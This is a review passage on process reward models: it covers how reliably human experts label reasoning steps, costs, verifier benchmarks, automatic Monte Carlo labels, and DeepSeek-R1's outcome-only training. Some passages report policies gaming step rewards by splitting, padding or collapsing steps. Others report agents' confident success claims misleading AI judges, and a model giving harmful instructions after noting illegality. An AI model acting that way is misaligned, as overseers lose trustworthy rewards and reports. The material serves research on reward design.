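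Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 200 solutions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They found that five of the 42 proofs graders had accepted in full, about one in eight, contained a false step or left out a necessary part of the argument. A human expert confirmed this.

In one of the five, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. An ant travels from one corner of the large rectangle to the opposite one, moving each time between neighbouring corners of one small rectangle, and the task is to prove that it must use some small rectangle at least twice. The solution claimed that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle, which leaves only parallel strips. This is false, because you can cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half vertically. The vertical cut stops at a point that is a corner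 of the two lower pieces but not of the upper one, so this division is allowed. The rest of the proof counts the ant's moves along strips, so it fails as well.

Another accepted solution used a nonexistent theorem to get a probability of 1/2, even though the graders had the official solution, which gives about 1/3. A third accepted solution left out half of the proof, and that half takes up more than a page of the official solution.

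These are more serious than the quibbles about wording in DeepMind's study. Five solutions out of 200 hardly matter for a test set, but in training, a policy would earn full reward for proofs that look right to experts but are wrong.

### Agreement falls as problems get harder

Pandit and colleagues do not report how often two graders gave the same step the same label before review. The best figures on this come from ProcessBench, for which Zheng and colleagues had three experts look for the first error in each solution. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three had given the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

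The table shows how the results changed with difficulty. The last two columns give the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts agreed.

| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | First three agreed: error present | First three agreed: no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
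| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first column covers open models from 2024, so it gives little evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The agreement figures should stay relevant longer because they measure people. Experts agreed less on solutions with an error, partly because all three had to choose the same step out of five to nine, while for a correct solution they only had to agree that it was correct.

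Both columns leave out the discarded solutions. If they are included, the first three experts agreed on slightly less than half of everything they read, and each usable label required between five and six expert judgements.

The experts also hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves, even though they only had to check solutions. This made them slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which are not available for unsolved problems.

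Discarding solutions that experts disagree on makes sense when building a test. During training, however, the policy keeps producing such solutions, and the reward model has to score them. If the reward model was trained only on solutions that experts agreed on, its training data don't show how to score the disputed ones.

### Ten minutes per solution in science and logic

Labeling steps can take much less time. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected labels on 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three graders with bachelor's degrees (in the relevant subject for the science problems) looked for the first error in each solution, named its type and explained it. Each grader took about 10 minutes per solution. The solutions averaged 13.7 steps, so a grader who read to the end spent about 44 seconds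 per step.

The graders earned $2 per solution, or $12 an hour. At that wage, the 215,000 hours estimated for olympiad proofs would cost about $2.6 million, and mathematicians with graduate degrees would presumably charge more.

When the three graders disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasons and could accept or rebut them. If they still disagreed, they did a second round. The researchers discarded a solution if all three verdicts still differed, or if the final answer was wrong but the graders had found no mistake. They discarded about 15% of solutions, half as many as ProcessBench.

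That doesn't show that science and logic are easier to grade, because ProcessBench's researchers brought in new experts, whereas Sun and colleagues let the original graders persuade each other. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead an unsure grader to give in to a confident one. The published agreement figures appear to have been measured after these discussions. Among the solutions that remained, the share on which all three graders agreed ranged from 72% in mixed logical reasoning to 92% in inductive reasoning. As in ProcessBench, they agreed less often when a solution had an error. In physics, they were unanimous on 93% of correct solutions and 80% of faulty ones.

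### How well models find the errors

Researchers use these test sets to measure how well models find errors, usually with a score called balanced F1. It combines a verifier's accuracy on correct items (a) and on faulty ones (b):

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that accepts everything is right about all the correct items and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 0.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading PRM trained on automatic rather than human labels, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench. On Hard2Verify it accepted 56% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 28% of the faulty ones, for a score of 37.3. Judging by the percentages, this score probably includes only 18 correct solutions, because the researchers used half of the data to choose the PRM's cutoff. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but a 41-point drop is too large to be due to sampling chance.

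When verifiers had to label every step, the same PRM caught only 22% of the incorrect steps and scored 35.5. GPT-5 caught 79%, accepted 94% of the correct steps and scored 85.8. Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting incorrect work. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, located the first error in about 1% of the faulty solutions. The researchers also compared how well three models checked solutions from different models, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. A verifier that is good enough at the start of training may therefore not be good enough once the policy has improved.

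*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small model that checks solutions comes to accept wrong steps. In one example, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model repeated the error in its written check and approved the step. The model's tendency to accept or reject a step could be detected in its internal activations before it began writing the check. The researchers could make the model stricter by changing those activations, but it then also rejected more correct steps.

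The best scores on Hard2Verify have barely changed since GPT-5. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured 83.9 for GPT-5.4 when it labelled every step, or 85.3 with the original instructions, and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. They also formed a jury from three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Each copy listed the errors it found, and then the three debated them. The jury scored 82.3, 13 points more than its best single member, and cost about 6 cents per solution.

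A majority vote did much worse than debate, because the jurors seldom flagged the same step. Rejecting every step that any juror flagged recovered most of the gain.

It is unclear how much better a verifier could do against these labels. A verifier that correctly rejected the proof about the ant would lose points, because the original graders had accepted every step. The same problem may affect scores on LSR-Ben, where GPT-5.5 pointed to an earlier step than the graders did in 42% of the faulty solutions. Sun and colleagues treat these earlier flags as false alarms, but some could be real mistakes that three people with ten minutes each overlooked.

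LSR-Ben also shows how poorly step labels from mathematics transfer to other subjects. Zheng and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K's human labels. It scored 56.5 on ProcessBench but averaged only 18.7 across the nine fields of LSR-Ben. The large Qwen PRM scored 37.4 on LSR-Ben, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 63.8 without extended thinking.

### Proofs at research level

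First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from its contributors' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a round that accepted four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams built on publicly available models. The systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and two or three mathematicians refereed each solution.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the referees' reports to build a test for verifiers. They first removed one system's solutions, which each contained many errors. Of the remaining 30 or so, they kept the 16 that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions.

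Verifiers also did worse at this level. Barkallah and colleagues found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify by pooling eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, though pooling also produced more false alarms. On the research proofs, a single run of the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that referees had identified, and further runs raised this only to 71%. Nie and colleagues saw a similar drop with gpt-oss-120b. When their verifier could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it filtered out 85% of the faulty ones in Hard2Verify but only 58% on First Proof's problems.

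The 16 research proofs contain 24 labelled errors. Barkallah and colleagues say the set is very small because it is hard to get mathematicians to record both where a proof fails and why.

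## Long reasoning traces and agent runs: deciding what counts as a step

The solutions in PRM800K and Hard2Verify were fairly tidy, but the traces of current reasoning models include false starts, expressions of doubt, repeated checks of earlier results and sometimes corrections of the model's own mistakes. For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 931 traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 working on problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The traces average about 191 paragraphs each (177,687 in total), while a typical Hard2Verify solution has nine steps.

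The graders who labelled science and logic problems for LSR-Ben took 44 seconds per step. At that pace, one of these traces would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes to read, and all 931 would take about 2,200 hours. More graders could do that work, but someone would first have to decide where each step begins and how to label a mistake that the model later corrects.

### Where to cut a trace

Chen and colleagues split reasoning traces at blank lines, so each paragraph is a step. They labelled the kind of thinking in each one, using 17 categories such as deduction, hypothesis and self-checking. They gave exactly one label to 82.2% of the paragraphs, so a blank line usually separates one kind of thinking from the next. When they split 100 traces into sentences instead, they got 1.63 times as many steps. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 AIME traces from a smaller model, treats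 every non-empty line as a segment.

How a trace is split may not matter much for a statistical study, and Chen and colleagues found broadly the same patterns with sentences as with paragraphs, but it matters more for rewards. If every correct step gets one point, cutting a sound trace into sentences instead of paragraphs raises its reward by about 63% without changing a word. If steps are cut at blank lines, which the policy itself writes, training could raise the reward just by making paragraphs shorter. Averaging the points instead of adding them up would remove that incentive, but then a policy could offset one bad paragraph with twenty trivial ones.

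Larger units are easier for people to read. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) cut traces at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation. Traces in their dataset, DeltaBench, average 16 sections. But a section may contain dozens of paragraphs, and one wrong paragraph makes the whole section incorrect, so the annotators also recorded the first wrong step in each incorrect section.

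### Three ways to reward a repaired mistake

Suppose a reasoning model solves the baker's problem like this:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. 72 − 12 = 60 rolls to sell.
3. 60 ÷ 4 = 16 bags.
4. 16 × $3 = $48.
5. Wait, 16 bags would take 64 rolls, and there are only 60.
6. So it must be 15 bags.
7. 15 × $3 = $45.
8. $45 − $10 = $35.

The model corrects its error later in the trace and reaches the right answer. The table shows how the trace scores under three labelling rules if a correct step earns 1 point and an incorrect step loses 1. The last column is calculated from invented percentages.

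| Step | Everything from the first mistake on is incorrect | A step is correct if it is true and does not rest on an error | Change in the chance of a right answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 72 rolls | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| 2: 60 rolls | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| 3: 16 bags | −1 | −1 | −40 |
| 4: $48 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 5: "Wait" | −1 | +1 | +50 |
| 6: 15 bags | −1 | +1 | +10 |
| 7: $45 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
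| 8: $35 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| **Total** | **−4** | **+4** | **+30** |
| **Total for the five-step solution ending in $38** | **−1** | **−1** | **−70** |

The left-hand rule, which is DeepMind's, suited short solutions that seldom recovered from a mistake, but here it gives the repaired solution a lower total than the wrong one. Once the policy has written "16 bags", it loses a point for every further step, so it gets the highest total by finishing quickly with the wrong answer. If graders stop at the first mistake, as PRM800K's mostly did, steps 4 to 8 have no labels and the reward model learns nothing from the repair. Scoring each solution by its worst step gives both solutions −1. A separate reward for the final answer would put the repaired solution ahead again, but the step labels would still discourage the repair.

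The middle rule, from Hard2Verify, gives credit for the correction, but also for padding such as "Let me check that 6 × 12 is 72. Yes, it is."

Under the progress rule on the right, such a check gets almost no reward. The "wait" in step 5 gets the largest reward, but only because step 3 lowered the chance. A solution without the detour would also total +30, so the policy neither gains nor loses reward by making mistakes and then fixing them. A developer who wants shorter traces would have to add a penalty for length. The greater difficulty is still that graders can't determine these chances by reading.

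Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, often checked their first answers, but the checks rarely helped. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In 62 cases where a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, the researchers cut the trace after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then found the right answer in 43 cases.

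One successful repair in their data takes three paragraphs. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 finds that its calculated area for a triangle, 81, contradicts the problem, which gives one part of the triangle an area of 288. In the second, it traces the error to coordinates taken from code meant only for drawing the figure, and in the third it starts over. A grader could credit any one of these paragraphs, although the repair needed all three.

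### DeltaBench: experts label sections of long traces

DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. The annotators held master's degrees or doctorates, mostly in mathematics or computer science. Three annotated each trace, two reviewers checked it, and five specialists spot-checked the dataset.

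For each section, annotators recorded whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained effective reflection. These separate labels avoid part of the problem with the baker's trace, because an annotator can mark "16 bags" as an error and the later "wait" as effective reflection. A developer can then decide how to combine the labels.

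He et al. report that 27% of sections were redundant and about 67.8% of reflections were useless. The researchers used automatic checks to pick traces that were likely to contain errors, so these figures don't describe ordinary traces. The definitions also depend on hindsight. A section counts as useful if it can help lead to the right answer, and a reflection counts as effective if it does lead there. A sound reflection that rules out a method would therefore count as useless if the model then made an unrelated slip and ended with a wrong answer.

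Expert annotation of DeltaBench's long traces was moderately priced, at about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 for the dataset and 94 cents per section. At that price, 800,000 labelled sections would cost about $750,000. To check consistency, He and colleagues had parts of the data annotated more than once, and they required revisions where consistency was too low. They do not publish an agreement rate, so it is unclear how often two experts would give a section the same label.

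Reward models built for shorter solutions did poorly on these traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which did well on ProcessBench, found only 28% of the faulty sections, and 29% of the sections it flagged were faulty. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, found 57%, and 37% of its flags were correct. Both models are old now, but the prompted models' scores also fell as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, which suggests that length was part of the difficulty.

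### Readers who tried to predict the response

The progress rule needs an estimate of how a trace will end. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked people for a similar prediction in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as asking how to smuggle drugs across a border. Seven computer science graduate students at Brown University read 60 of the traces and predicted whether the model's response would be safe (a refusal, for example) or would give the harmful help.

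One group of students first received 100 example traces labelled with the outcome, and the other received only instructions. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two graders.

| Group | Accuracy | F1 for safe responses | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 100 labelled examples | 76% | 0.52 | 0.290 |
| Without examples | 78% | 0.57 | 0.502 |

The accuracy overstates how well the students did, because up to 75% of the responses in the study's datasets were unsafe, and a student who always answered "unsafe" might have done about as well. The F1 score is a better measure of the task's difficulty because it combines the share of safe responses the students identified with the share of their "safe" answers that were correct.

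The examples seem to have hurt the students' performance. In interviews afterwards, the students said they had relied on cues such as the length of the trace or the word "illegal", which did not reliably predict the response. One spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy. With only seven people, the difference between the groups could also be due to who was in each group.

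The students found the work tiring. One compared reading the 100 examples to reading a book and estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours, while another estimated 20. One said that annotators would need to be paid at least $20 an hour to work with reasonable care. At that rate, studying the examples would cost $240 to $400 per person before they made any predictions.

But longer study might not have helped much, because the traces often failed to reveal what the model would do. In one, the model recognised that the task was illegal and then gave instructions anyway. None of the students complained that the English was hard to follow. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the model's internal activations for the same 100 examples, predicted the responses better than either group. Chan and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning can mislead people about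 the outcome. This is further evidence that graders should judge whether a step is sound, and not where it will lead. (Whether developers should reward this text at all is a separate dispute.)

### Agents: the steps are actions

An AI agent takes actions, such as clicking a button or running a command, and observes the results. Its run is easy to divide into steps because each action is one. Judging whether an action was a mistake is harder, and correcting a mistake may not undo its effects. If a model writes "16 bags" and later corrects it, the error only adds some text, but an agent that emails the wrong person cannot undo that by sending another email.

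In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether agents had completed tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, in runs of up to 100 steps. They judged each run as a whole and did not label individual steps. Six graduate students in computer science annotated 1,128 runs, with three of them reading every screenshot, action and written thought in each run. The three were unanimous on 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers decided the rest together, and the researchers dropped 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019.

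Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. The paper reports a value of 0.797 for a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance. With two possible verdicts and 83.3% agreement, the standard formula gives at most about 0.67, so the calibration presumably accounts for the difference. Even the lower figure is well above the 0.34 for DeepMind's reasoning traces, although the runs were much longer. The annotators could check most tasks against something visible, such as a saved file or a changed setting.

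The whole process took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per run. Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate that training a reward model needs about a hundred times as much data, which would take 80,000 hours at the same rate, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. They used AI judges to label their training data instead, and kept only the runs on which several strong judges agreed. In their tests, every AI judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5–7%. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account, so a confident claim of success could mislead them.

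Although the verdicts cover whole runs, they partly depend on how the agent reached its answer. A run fails if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer in the environment, even if the answer is correct. Annotators also scored successful runs from 0 to 1 for efficiency and for keeping to the user's intent. A stray action that the agent reverses, such as adding an item to a shopping cart and removing it, lowers the intent score to 0.5. A stray action with a lasting effect, such as deleting mail that the agent was only supposed to read, lowers it to 0. This rule is workable for repaired mistakes because the score depends on what remains changed at the end. However, it scores the run as a whole, so it does not identify which action the policy should avoid.

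### Which defects annotators recognise

*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in how coding agents work, whether or not they finish the task. Two annotators checked each of 200 runs for 11 defects, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives the first two annotators' agreement on seven of the defects, before the third person's decisions.

| Defect | Description | Cohen's kappa |
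|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | Repeats almost the same action when nothing has changed | 0.77 |
| Long chain | The run keeps growing without consolidating its progress | 0.75 |
| Dead step | Nothing later uses the result of an action | 0.72 |
| Tool call chain | Goes round in a loop of the same few actions | 0.66 |
| Context window thrashing | Loads a lot of information and discards it before using it properly | 0.64 |
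| Wrapper workflow | A component passes work on without adding anything | 0.52 |
| Weak tool | A suitable tool exists, but the agent rarely manages to use it | 0.47 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to how directly a defect shows in the record. That explanation fits better than the size of the defect, since a long chain involves the whole run and still has a kappa of 0.75. With 200 runs, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the gap between duplicate steps and context window thrashing could be chance, but the gap between duplicate steps and weak tools is too large for chance to explain.

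Even identifying a duplicate step requires judgement. An agent that runs the same tests twice may be wasting time, but if it edited the code in between, the second run is sensible, and the instructions exempt it. The kappa of 0.77 measures only whether annotators agreed that a run contained a duplicate step somewhere. For a step-wise reward, they would also have to agree on which action was the duplicate.

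*CodeTracer* (2026) comes closer to that. Its annotators started from a failed test and traced the problem back through the decisions that caused it, until they reached an action with no faulty step before it. Two people did this independently for 15% of the runs, and their kappa for the step that caused the failure was 0.73. A failed test gives both annotators the same starting point, which a page of exploratory mathematics does not. In successful runs, annotators marked redundant steps and trial and error, including actions the agent later reversed.

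### Disagreements that more graders would not settle

More labour would solve some of these problems. With enough money, a developer could have three people read every trace, pay them to take their time and have senior reviewers examine the disputed cases. When OSReward's reviewers rechecked its hardest runs, they found 18 verdicts that were simply wrong, and more checking makes such errors rarer.

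Annotators can also disagree because the question they are asked is ambiguous. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), two people counted how often a model backtracked, meaning that it gave up one approach for another. If a model proposes four approaches in a row, that could count as four backtracks, one or none. On 20 shared traces, the annotators' counts had a rank correlation of 0.91, so they largely agreed on which traces had more backtracking. That is enough for comparing models, but it does not show that the annotators marked the same places, which step labels would require.

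Repetition raises the same difficulty. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a tool that flags failures in long traces, such as needless repetition. Four language-model researchers reviewed its flags and confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision. Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators counted more kinds of restatement as repetition than the tool did. A fifth annotator would not decide whether restating an earlier result is a waste of words or a useful reminder. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reviewed and reorganised earlier information more often in traces that reached the right answer, so penalising every restatement could do harm.

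Better definitions can raise agreement. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators classified the reasoning in models' traces with a kappa of only 0.29, which rose to 0.48 after they relabelled the traces under a revised scheme. But a rule that graders apply consistently can still be a bad reward. Two people could agree on the first mistake in the baker's trace, and DeepMind's rule would still favour the solution that ends in $38.

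## Qwen and DeepSeek-R1: replacing human step labels

OpenAI published PRM800K in 2023. By December of that year, researchers at Peking University, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and elsewhere had found a way to label steps without human graders, using only a program that checks final answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without any step labels. Two of the researchers who had worked on the automatic labels were core contributors to the model.

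### Finishing a solution eight times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after that step and had another model, the completer, finish it several times. A program then compared each final answer with the known one. Labels made this way are called Monte Carlo labels, after the statistical term for estimates from repeated random trials.

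Suppose a solution to the baker's problem stops after "16 bags" and the completer continues it eight times. Five continuations carry on with 16 bags and end in $38. The other three notice that 16 bags would take 64 rolls, go back to 15 and end in $35. The result can become a label in two ways:

- **Soft label:** the share of continuations that succeed, here 3/8 = 0.375.
- **Hard label:** 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, here 1.

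The hard label therefore counts "16 bags" as a correct step. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between reward models trained on the two kinds of label and used hard labels, which were simpler to train on.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems by generating eight continuations from each step. If the solutions averaged seven steps, that makes about 25 million continuations. This took a lot of computation, but they judged it much cheaper than paying people to label the steps.

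To check the labels, they marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four continuations per step and a completer of 70 billion parameters, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the match worse, because each extra attempt raises the chance that a wrong step is labeled correct. If a completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of attempts, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

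Correct steps can fail the same test. On a hard problem, a completer may reach the right answer in only 10% of attempts even after a perfect first step. There is then a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. Soft labels are not all-or-nothing, but they cannot separate correct steps from incorrect ones either. A score of 0.375 may belong to the incorrect "16 bags" with a completer that is good at catching slips, or to the correct "60 rolls to sell" with a completer that is bad at division. Eight trials also give only a rough estimate. When the true chance of success is 37.5%, the count usually falls between one and five successes.

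These labels were still useful for training. The table shows the accuracy of two small policies before training, after PPO with an ORM, and after PPO with a reward at the end of every step.

| Policy and test | Before | ORM rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
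| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards did better than a learned ORM in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the comparison did not include a program that checks the answers, which would have been available for these problems. After training, Mistral-7B wrote 256 solutions to each problem in a set from MATH. The PRM picked a right answer for 41.1% of the problems, while taking the most common answer gave 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy.

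### Qwen compares three sources of labels

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba first built its own PRMs with Monte Carlo labels and was disappointed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) then compared these labels with PRM800K and with labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step of the solutions.

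They tested the resulting PRMs in two ways. In best-of-8, a PRM chose one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first error in a solution, and the table gives its balanced F1 score.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
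| Monte Carlo, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model-judged, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though the human-labelled set had less than a third as many samples as Qwen's own sets. Monte Carlo labels gave the best results only on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of the correct solutions and located 12% of the errors. A completer that often fails from a sound step would produce labels that teach the PRM to make such mistakes. The PRM trained on the model's judgements was too lenient. It accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located only 22% of the errors.

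The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. PRM800K uses different problems, with solutions written by GPT-4. OpenAI chose many of those solutions because an earlier reward model had wrongly scored them highly, and some of PRM800K's advantage may come from that selection.

In best-of-8, the four PRMs scored within two points of one another, and none matched the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. Their order also changed. Zhang and colleagues write that human labels did worst here, but the *Math-Shepherd* labels are lower in their table. The change in order helps explain an older disagreement, in which Wang, Li and colleagues reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K at choosing solutions to MATH problems, which was a test of final answers.

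A PRM that rejects bad reasoning can lose points on such a test, because some of the solutions it rejects have the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step, which a final-answer check misses. On average over the benchmark's four problem sets, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the faulty step in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

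OpenAI's method of multiplying step scores does not suit Monte Carlo labels. A Monte Carlo score already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues got better results with such PRMs by using only the score after the last step, which makes the PRM work much like an ORM.

### Labels on which two methods agree

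Zhang and colleagues improved their data by combining the two automatic methods. They kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model put the first error at the same step, about 40% of the 860,000. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model's judgements.

The filter would probably discard the baker's solution because the two methods would disagree about where the first error is. Three of eight continuations recovered from "16 bags", so the hard label for step 3 is "correct", and the first label of 0 might not come until step 5, where the solution ends in $38. The judging model would probably flag step 3. The filter will tend to discard mistakes that a model can repair and keep the ones it can't, so it is less suited to long traces, where repairs are common.

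For the Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of continuations that must succeed for a step to count as correct. They tried every cut-off from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance got worse as it rose. The labels worked best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight continuations failed. In a larger experiment, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally before the filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterwards.

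Qwen's two released PRMs, built with this filter, scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Automatic labels can therefore train a model to find errors better than PRM800K did, at least on problems of this kind. The larger model did much worse on the olympiad proofs of Hard2Verify. Both automatic methods relied on Qwen models, which may share blind spots, and a filter based on agreement cannot remove an error that both methods make. Qwen also still needed human labels for testing, even after replacing them in training, because it took ProcessBench's human labels to show that the first Monte Carlo PRMs were poor at finding errors.

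### DeepSeek-R1: rewards for the final answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used no step labels. They trained their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two rewards, neither of which depended on the content of the reasoning. The first was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing mathematics answers with the known ones and running code against tests. The second was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

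The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also does without PPO's value function. For each question, the policy writes a group of 16 solutions, and each gets credit according to how it compares with the group:

credit = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions to the baker's problem end in $35, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for the markers. Every token in a correct solution then gets a credit of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

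This also penalises the sound first step of a failed solution, but the other solutions in the group can correct for it. Suppose all 16 solutions are equally long and begin with "72 rolls". That step gets 1.73 four times and −0.58 twelve times, which adds up to zero. If "15 bags" appears only in right solutions, it always gets positive credit. Comparing solutions within the group can therefore partly replace step labels, but it fails when all 16 solutions are wrong, because every credit is then zero.

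During training, DeepSeek's model generated 512 solutions per update over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues estimate that this training cost $202,000 in rented computing time, not counting the base model. At DeltaBench's prices, 800,000 labels on sections of long traces would cost more than three times as much.

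The later DeepSeek-R1 still relied on some human work. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A model rewrote others using these as examples, and people checked the results. The new policy first learned to imitate the rewritten traces. Guo and colleagues then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered scores on coding tests.

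They also tried PRMs and gave up on them. In their view, PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, but their advantages in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. They gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since models may label steps badly and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources. They report no scores for these attempts, and they add that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable. Later work lets us test each reason.

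### Can anyone define a step?

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports the same difficulty. Traces were split into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags. The rewards came from a judging model, rules that matched intermediate values, or the policy's own uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset. Any reward that seemed plausible suited only one kind of task, such as linear algebra but not logical inference.

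A policy can also exploit the definition, because it controls where its steps end. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, one policy learned to write a single step and stop. In another run, the policy packed the full solution into one long step. The PRM then has only one step to score, so the step-wise reward becomes a reward for the whole answer.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes the opposite behaviour. One of its rewards weighted the average step score at 40% and the verdict on the solution at 60%, and policies trained on it wrote more and more steps. Trivial steps can offset bad ones in an average.

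Still, step rewards have improved policies in mathematics when simple rules divided solutions into steps, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with PRM800K. DeepSeek's first reason is strong for general reasoning and very long traces, but for tidy mathematical solutions a rough definition of a step is often good enough, provided that the reward does not depend on the number of steps.

### Can a model judge steps well enough?

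Qwen published its comparison in the same month as DeepSeek's first report, and the comparison's results already weaken the second reason. Models have since become better at judging steps and need less labelled data. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to judge steps from about 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome.

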